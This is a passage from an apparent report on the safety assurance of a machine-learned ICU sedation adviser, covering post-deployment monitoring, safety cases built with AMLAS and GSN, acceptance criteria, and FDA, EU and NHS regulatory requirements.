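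A trial can also enroll complex patients without testing the policy's doses on them. If the policy defers to staff for nearly all of these patients, both groups receive usual care, and similar outcomes are not evidence about its doses. The trial report should give the number of complex patients who received a different dose from the one staff would have given. In a trial of advice, this requires asking staff for their intended dose before showing them the advice, as the bedside design already does.

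### Monitoring in use

Hospitals will use a policy on more patients than any trial included, and both the patients and the policy will change. The table gives examples of what to monitor. Its numbers are illustrative, and each hospital would need to set its own using data from its silent trial.

| What to monitor | What a change might mean | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Signed deviations for each drug, by complexity | Different patients, new habits among staff, or a fault in the data | Investigate if the rate in any group doubles within a month |
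| Overrides | Better or worse advice, or more or less careful staff | Have experts review 50 accepted doses, blinded, if the rate halves |
| Near misses, including doses that a hard limit blocked | The policy is reaching dangerous situations more often | Suspend advice for the affected group above a set number |
| Low pressure within an hour of an accepted increase | Harmful doses are getting past staff | Suspend increases and review every case |
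| Missing or unusual inputs | A broken monitor or a change in charting | Defer immediately |

Hospitals should report counts of overrides and deviations alongside the hours of advice they cover, because ten overrides in 1,000 hours of advice for complex patients is a much lower rate than ten in 50. They should also count the hours when the policy deferred, since a fall in deviations could mean only that it has stopped advising on the patients about whom it used to disagree with clinicians.

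A falling override rate is especially hard to interpret, because the advice may have improved or nurses may have stopped checking it. A blinded expert review of accepted doses can help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers consider a larger share of those doses dangerous than before, the nurses are probably checking less carefully.

Monitoring also has to detect *drift*, a change over time in the patients, the treatment or the data. If a unit switches its usual sedative from propofol to dexmedetomidine, deviations may rise sharply even though the policy hasn't changed. If staff start following the policy's advice, deviations will fall whether or not the policy is good. Retraining the policy on those records would then train it partly on its own recommendations, making its agreement with clinicians circular. Recording what staff intended to do before they saw the advice helps separate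 their own judgment from the policy's influence.

Each new version needs the hazard tests again, and a silent trial if its recommendations have changed much. The log should record which version produced each dose. Munoz and colleagues found that trial reports often gave incomplete information about algorithm versions, which leaves hospitals unsure whether they are using the system that researchers tested.

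Withdrawal triggers for rare events have to balance false alarms against delay. The 20-bed unit described earlier would expect about two harmful recommendations a year. If it suspends the policy after five in a year, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year when the true rate is still two. If the rate has tripled to six, the unit has only a 71% chance of suspending the policy within the year.

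Ten similar hospitals could do much better by pooling their reports. Together they would expect three or four harmful recommendations every two months. A trigger of eight in two months would have about a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 78% chance of catching a tripled rate. But a pooled total can hide a fault at a single site, so each hospital should also keep its own trigger. Any death that the policy plausibly caused should prompt an immediate review, whatever the counts.

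Even good monitoring can't show whether the policy improves outcomes, because if mortality falls after a hospital adopts it, it might have fallen anyway. Hospitals could adopt the policy in random order, so that those that haven't yet adopted it serve as a comparison.

The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the policy off, for which patients, and what staff will do instead. Nurses who have relied on the policy for two years may be slower at sedating a patient with a rare, complex condition when it is off, so they need regular practice with the unit's ordinary protocol. If the policy is withdrawn because of a fault that a silent trial could have revealed, it should go back to a silent trial before anyone uses its advice again.

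## Putting the evidence into a safety case

The developers of a sedation policy may have thousands of pages of test results, expert reviews and trial data by the time a hospital considers using it. A safety case organises this material into an argument that others can check.

A safety case starts with a *claim* that could turn out to be false, for example that the system never recommends a substantial rise in propofol when a patient's mean arterial pressure is below 60 mmHg. The *context* is the patients, software version and hospital that the claim covers. The *evidence* might be 3,000 test cases without a failure. The *argument* is the reason these cases support the claim, perhaps that they resemble the unit's own patients. The argument also depends on *assumptions*, such as that the pressure readings are correct.

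A *challenge* is a reason the claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, the sensor that measures arterial pressure should sit level with the patient's heart. If it sits 10 cm too low, the reading is about 7 mmHg too high. A true pressure of 55 then reads as 62, so a limit set at 60 doesn't apply. The developers could raise the limit, have nurses check the sensor before accepting an increase, or make a weaker claim. If they have no good response, they should leave the challenge in the safety case where readers can see it.

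Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a standard called Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim branches into narrower ones, and each branch should end in a piece of evidence. A diamond marks an unfinished branch, so readers can find the gaps quickly, but they still have to judge the quality of the evidence on the finished branches.

### The stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, has six stages, each adding part of the argument. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for software that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian.

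| Stage | What the team does | Example for a sedation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | The policy must not worsen low blood pressure |
| Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements and validates them | No rise in propofol above 0.25 mg/kg/h at a mean pressure below 60 |
| Data management | Specifies the data, and keeps separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Records must include patients with heart failure |
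| Model learning | Trains candidate models, logs the choices made and selects one | The log explains the reward weights |
| Verification | Tests every requirement, independently of the developers and on data they have not seen | Hazard tests on another hospital's records |
| Deployment | Tests the component inside the whole system and logs its errors | A silent trial on live data |

Hawkins and colleagues warn that machine-learning developers often leave requirements implicit in the data. This is particularly risky for rare events, because the data contain too few examples to define what the system should do. They also require developers to consider the balance of the data, and cite an analysis of a model for detecting acute kidney failure, which found that 93.6% of the training data came from men. Balancing the data has limits for rare patients, though. Counting each of 200 complex stays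 ten times would give those stays more weight in training, but it would add no information about any other patients.

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They argue that requirements should cover sequences of actions, because a single action often can't show whether the overall behaviour is safe. They also replace AMLAS's three data sets with plans for training, testing and verification, since their program generates its own data in a simulator. A sedation policy learned from records needs both separate data sets and tests of whole sequences.

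Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. It met all three requirements in the developers' 1,000 random tests. A verification team then ran two more sets of tests.

| Result | 500 random missions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle |
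|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle did not meet the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise the developers to return to an earlier stage. A sedation policy could likewise pass when tested on a random sample of patients but fail on complex ones, so the verification team should test the policy separately on complex patients.

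The passing results are also weaker than they look. With 500 missions, the 95% interval around 60.8% runs from about 57% to 65%, so the true success rate could be below the required 60%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones appears to apply to each mission, but the tests compare it with the average across missions. If three-quarters of missions had 10 such steps and the rest had 32, the average would still be 15.5.

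The paper's printed formulas also contain an error. They define outcome 2 as a collision and then require it in at least 60% of missions. This is presumably a slip, since the reported results make sense, but it shows why someone should check each formula against the plain-language requirement.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements for the whole system are right. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, rate its treatment of human–AI interaction as "minimal". They prefer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts consider what would happen if each action by the clinician or the system were omitted, wrong or mistimed. The criticism is largely fair, although Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to allow for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept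 a computer's advice too readily. Hagiwara and colleagues' analysis leaves out data quality and algorithm failures, so it could not replace AMLAS. A sedation team could use AMLAS for the policy and STPA for the nurse, policy and pump together.

### A safety case for sepsis treatment

Jia and colleagues built a safety case around the sepsis policy they had redesigned to make fewer sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Their top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is under control. They don't claim to have eliminated the risk, because it depends partly on each patient's condition.

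The argument has one branch for fluids and one for vasopressors, and the vasopressor branch splits into the six hazards the team had identified. Jia and colleagues developed the argument for one of these hazards, a sudden change in dose. They argue that six barriers control it: clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, the evaluation of the policy, its design, the choice of patient data, and the policy's *interpretability*, meaning how well clinicians can understand what its recommendations depend on.

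This leaves out fluids, the other five vasopressor hazards and any use in a hospital. Jia and colleagues mark the unfinished branches and present the work as preparation for clinical studies, so the omissions aren't misleading. But a hospital could not use this safety case to justify giving the policy's advice to patients.

The finished branch also has weaknesses. Four of its six barriers concern how the developers built and tested the policy. They make a bad recommendation less likely, but they can't stop one that has reached the screen. A pump alarm may detect a kinked line, but it won't necessarily detect a harmful dose that a nurse has set on purpose. Clinicians are therefore the main barrier between a bad recommendation and the patient, but Jia and colleagues report no test of whether clinicians would stop one.

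As evidence of interpretability, Jia and colleagues ranked the measurements that best predicted whether the policy would recommend *any* vasopressor, ignoring the size of the dose. This ranking does not support the claim it needs to support, because a policy could use sensible measurements to decide whether to treat and still jump from the lowest dose to the highest.

Jia and colleagues plan a workflow in which doctors choose a dose before seeing the policy's recommendation, but they suggest that a hospital could drop this step once it has gained confidence in the policy. If it did, studies of doctors who had chosen first would no longer be good evidence of how well doctors catch errors, so the hospital would need to revise the safety case.

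Festor and colleagues also followed AMLAS when they tested the AI Clinician, and called their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself". The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes the wider project, which also aimed to review British and American requirements and test the system in safe settings before clinical use.

### A safety case for a sedation adviser

For a sedation policy that gives hourly advice, the top claim might be:

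> In one named hospital's ICU, version 1.0 of the adviser causes no more serious harm than usual care when it suggests hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine to trained nurses, who decide every dose themselves. The claim covers ventilated adults with healthy hearts and kidneys, a mean arterial pressure above 75 mmHg and no unusual drugs.

The context would define "serious harm", for example as death, a patient pulling out their own breathing tube, or ten minutes with a mean blood pressure below 55. The claim excludes the woman with heart failure because of her heart, kidneys and blood pressure of 66. It also excludes automatic dosing, even for patients who meet every condition.

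Six subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | Main evidence | Strongest objection | If the subclaim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system detects important deviations | Signed deviations for each drug, from past records and a silent trial | If the policy and the nurse make the same mistake, there is no deviation to detect | Return to a silent trial |
| It blocks or defers unsupported deviations | Tests on patients whom clinicians consider rare | The policy receives no diagnoses, so a rare patient can look common | Stop advice for every group that the filter misses |
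| It controls known hazards | Hazard tests and hard limits | The tests cover only dangers that someone imagined, and the limits need correct readings | Correct the system and test it on new cases |
| Experts have reviewed the remaining kinds of deviation | Blinded ratings by doctors, nurses and pharmacists | Reviewers see few cases and may prefer what they already do | Defer for any kind that they have not reviewed or cannot judge |
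| Nurses can catch the remaining errors | Simulations with the unit's nurses, including moderate errors | Their attention may fade after months of good advice | Tighten the dose limits, or stop using the adviser |
| Monitoring can stop use in time | Practice shutdowns and deliberate false faults | A rare harm may take more than a year to appear | Suspend advice until monitoring works |

Developers can test the second subclaim directly. Clinicians could pick 100 past patients whom they consider rare, and the developers could count how many would have received advice. If the filter lets 30 through, it does not detect what makes those 30 unusual, and the developers need to add diagnoses or a flag that staff set. If it lets none through, it could still miss up to about 3% of such patients. A flag also depends on someone having diagnosed the heart failure, so the system needs a limit based on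 blood pressure too.

The safeguards may protect patients less than their separate results suggest, because both are good at catching the same errors. Suppose 100 of the adviser's 100,000 recommendations a year are unsafe, and hard limits block 80 of them. If nurses stop 83% of the other 20, as doctors did with unsafe doses in Festor and colleagues' simulation, three or four unsafe doses reach patients. But the unsafe doses in that simulation were extreme, which are the ones that hard limits block. The 20 that remain will mostly be moderate errors, and if nurses stop only 40% of these, 12 reach patients. The developers should therefore measure how often nurses stop the unsafe doses that the limits let through.

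Even if all six subclaims are true, they don't establish the top claim, because they show only that the hospital can control errors that somebody recognises. A policy could still keep patients on ventilators a day longer by recommending slightly too much sedative in thousands of ordinary hours, with each dose looking reasonable. Only a comparison of outcomes, preferably from a randomised trial, could rule this out.

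Before that trial, the hospital should therefore claim only that the adviser is safe enough for a supervised study. The developers can revise the safety case at each stage of clinical testing, so that each version justifies only the next stage.

### Excluding complex patients, and including them later

The hospital can justify using the adviser for common patients without knowing how it would treat the woman. Common patients provide larger effective sample sizes, more hazard cases and more reliable trial results. This evidence wouldn't automatically apply to her, but it doesn't need to, because the claim covers only common patients.

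Excluding complex patients is a safety measure, so the hospital has to test it like any other. The exclusion could fail if a patient deteriorates between hourly checks or the record lacks a diagnosis. Staff might also remove a patient's exclusion flag to get the advice back. If the unit treats 20 complex patients a year and the exclusion misses one in ten, two a year will receive advice that nobody has justified. The hospital should count these cases and report them as failures, even if the patients are unharmed.

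The hospital excludes these patients because it does not yet have a good argument for using the adviser in their care. This does not imply that usual care is safer for them. The hospital can still run the policy silently for these patients and enrol them in a study.

To widen the scope, the developers need to decide which evidence still applies. Suppose they want to include patients with heart failure and healthy kidneys. Tests of the software's reliability, the display and the off switch would mostly still apply. The developers would need to show that the records contain enough similar patients, set new hazard limits, and obtain a new expert review and new outcome data. They should also repeat the simulation with nurses, because the dangerous doses would be different.

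The amount of outcome data depends on the harm they want to rule out. If a harm affects a proportion *p* of patients with or without the adviser, the number needed in each group to rule out an increase of *d* is roughly

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where 6.18 corresponds to an 80% chance of success with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting an increase as large as *d*. If 10% of these patients have dangerously low pressure after a dose increase, ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points takes about 110 patients in each group, and ruling out a rise of 5 points takes about 450. If 40% of them die, ruling out a 5-point rise in mortality takes about 1,190.

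A hospital network could get good evidence about blood pressure long before it got good evidence about deaths. Evidence on blood pressure, pain and ventilator time could justify a limited extension of the policy's use while the network continued to monitor deaths.

### What counts as safe enough

The developers need an *acceptance criterion*, which states how much risk is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving it from the performance of an existing system, from existing safety standards, or from the views of experts and users. For sedation, the users should include former patients and their families, because clinicians have no special authority to decide how much pain is worth a small reduction in the risk of death.

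The simplest criterion is that the adviser should do no worse than clinicians overall. This criterion compares the adviser with the care patients would get without it, and a large trial can test whether it is met. But overall mortality can fall while deaths among complex patients rise, as in the earlier example of a successful trial. The criterion is also lenient where clinicians do badly, so an adviser that misses pain as often as busy staff do would pass.

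Hospitals can rarely show that the adviser is no worse than clinicians in each subgroup, though requiring this seems to solve the problem. One unit with 20 complex patients a year would need more than a century to rule out the 5-point rise in mortality, while a hundred such units would need a little over a year. Each additional subgroup also makes a safe adviser more likely to fail. If an adviser is exactly as safe as clinicians in ten subgroups, and each study has an 80% chance of confirming this, the adviser has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten.

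If developers avoided these numbers by requiring only that no subgroup shows a statistically significant harm, the adviser would pass most easily in the smallest subgroups, where the least is known about the patients.

A third criterion, common in British safety engineering, is to reduce risk *as far as reasonably practicable*. Developers must keep adding safeguards until the cost or difficulty of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. They can apply this criterion without measuring mortality. For the woman, deferring to her nurse is easy and removes the risk of an untested recommendation, so the developers should make the system defer unless they have evidence that its advice would help her. However, the criterion sets no upper limit on the remaining risk, so a developer could keep an unacceptable risk because removing it would be expensive.

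It makes sense to combine the three criteria. Overall, the adviser should be no worse than usual care by more than a margin set in advance. In every group, it should stay below a maximum rate for each named hazard, and the developers should still reduce the remaining risk where they reasonably can. If a group is too small to show that the adviser stays below the maximum, the system should defer to clinicians for that group.

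This puts the burden of proof on the adviser, which not everyone will accept. If usual care is causing deaths among complex patients that the policy could prevent, withholding the policy also does harm. A randomised trial is a better response to that possibility than routine use, because it gives some patients the potential benefit and can show whether the benefit exists.

### What regulators ask for

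American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors. It must use medical information, such as a laboratory result, and support a professional's decision. It must also let that professional review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

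The sedation adviser would probably fail the first criterion because it uses many repeated measurements from a monitoring system. FDA treats such measurements as a pattern, but treats a single blood pressure result as medical information.

It would probably also fail the third criterion, because it recommends a specific dose and FDA expects exempt software to offer options without directing treatment. FDA allows software to give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but in its examples it excludes software that uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. Showing the nurse several reasonable doses might help with the third criterion but would not solve the problem with the first.

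*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, notes that FDA also considers whether a decision is time-critical. It criticises FDA for citing only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The complaint about the citation is fair, but more recent experiments with nurses and doctors support the concern.

If the hospital later wanted automatic dosing, the developers would also need to consider the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It recommends what manufacturers should submit on design, laboratory and other non-clinical testing, animal studies and labelling. Lenz explains in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that such systems create new kinds of risk because clinicians may be less involved in responding to changes in the patient.

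Retraining would change the adviser after approval, and Jia and colleagues noted in 2021 that the FDA was still working out how to regulate systems that change in this way. Manufacturers can now ask the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Retraining the adviser on newer records, with the same hazard tests, might fit such a plan. Extending the adviser to patients with heart failure would probably need a new submission, because it would change whom the device is for.

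FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, so none can require a safety case by itself. But FDA does recommend one in its guidance on infusion pumps, which could matter for a closed-loop system that controls a pump.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software that guides treatment by how much harm a wrong decision could do. A sedation adviser could fall into the highest class, since a wrong dose can kill. Its manufacturer would need an outside assessment, clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale. The manufacturer would also have to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The regulation does not require a safety case, but much of the evidence would be the same. Hagiwara and colleagues point out that the regulation predates the widespread use of AI and gives little guidance on how clinicians and AI interact.

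The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI medical devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk. A package of amendments, the Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

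England's National Health Service has the most explicit requirement for a safety case. Jia and colleagues reported in 2021 that its clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160, both require one. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to organisations that put the software into use, so a hospital can't simply rely on the developer's argument. Jia and colleagues add that these standards assume conventionally written software and don't suit programs that learn from data. AMLAS could help with this.

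### When a safety case becomes a search for confirmation

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. They start with the claim that it is safe and then look for evidence to support it. Even if each piece of evidence is accurate, the case can be misleading because nobody looked equally hard for evidence against the claim.

A flawed safety case contributed to the deaths of all 14 people aboard a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that those involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

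Developers of a learned policy face the same temptation. Jia and colleagues, for example, wrote the requirement on sudden dose changes themselves and then judged that their own redesigned policy met it. They published the figures, so others can dispute that judgment, but a team with no stake in the design would have been better placed to make it.

The usual reply is that independent people should challenge the case. AMLAS already requires independent verification, in proportion to how critical the system is. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the verification team exposed a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. But Imrie and colleagues designed both sets of tests, so the example illustrates the method and does not prove that it works in practice.

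The safety case needs independent challenge as well as independent testing of the policy, because the top claim or an assumption may be wrong. The hospital should appoint challengers who do not report to the developer and give them the data, software and time to build their own cases and argue that the adviser is unsafe. They might start with a patient with undiagnosed heart failure, or a night when one nurse has to cover three patients. The developers should state beforehand which results would make them withdraw each claim.

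The hospital can also estimate how many flaws the challengers have missed. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. If all flaws were equally easy to find, the total would be about 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four would remain. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the most obscure flaws.

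Challengers can share the developers' blind spots, particularly if they use the same records or trained in the same hospitals. At least one team should therefore include ICU nurses from another hospital and someone who treats the kinds of patient the claim excludes. If the challengers and developers still disagree, the safety case should include the challengers' objection in their own words, and someone outside both teams should decide whether the hospital may use the adviser.
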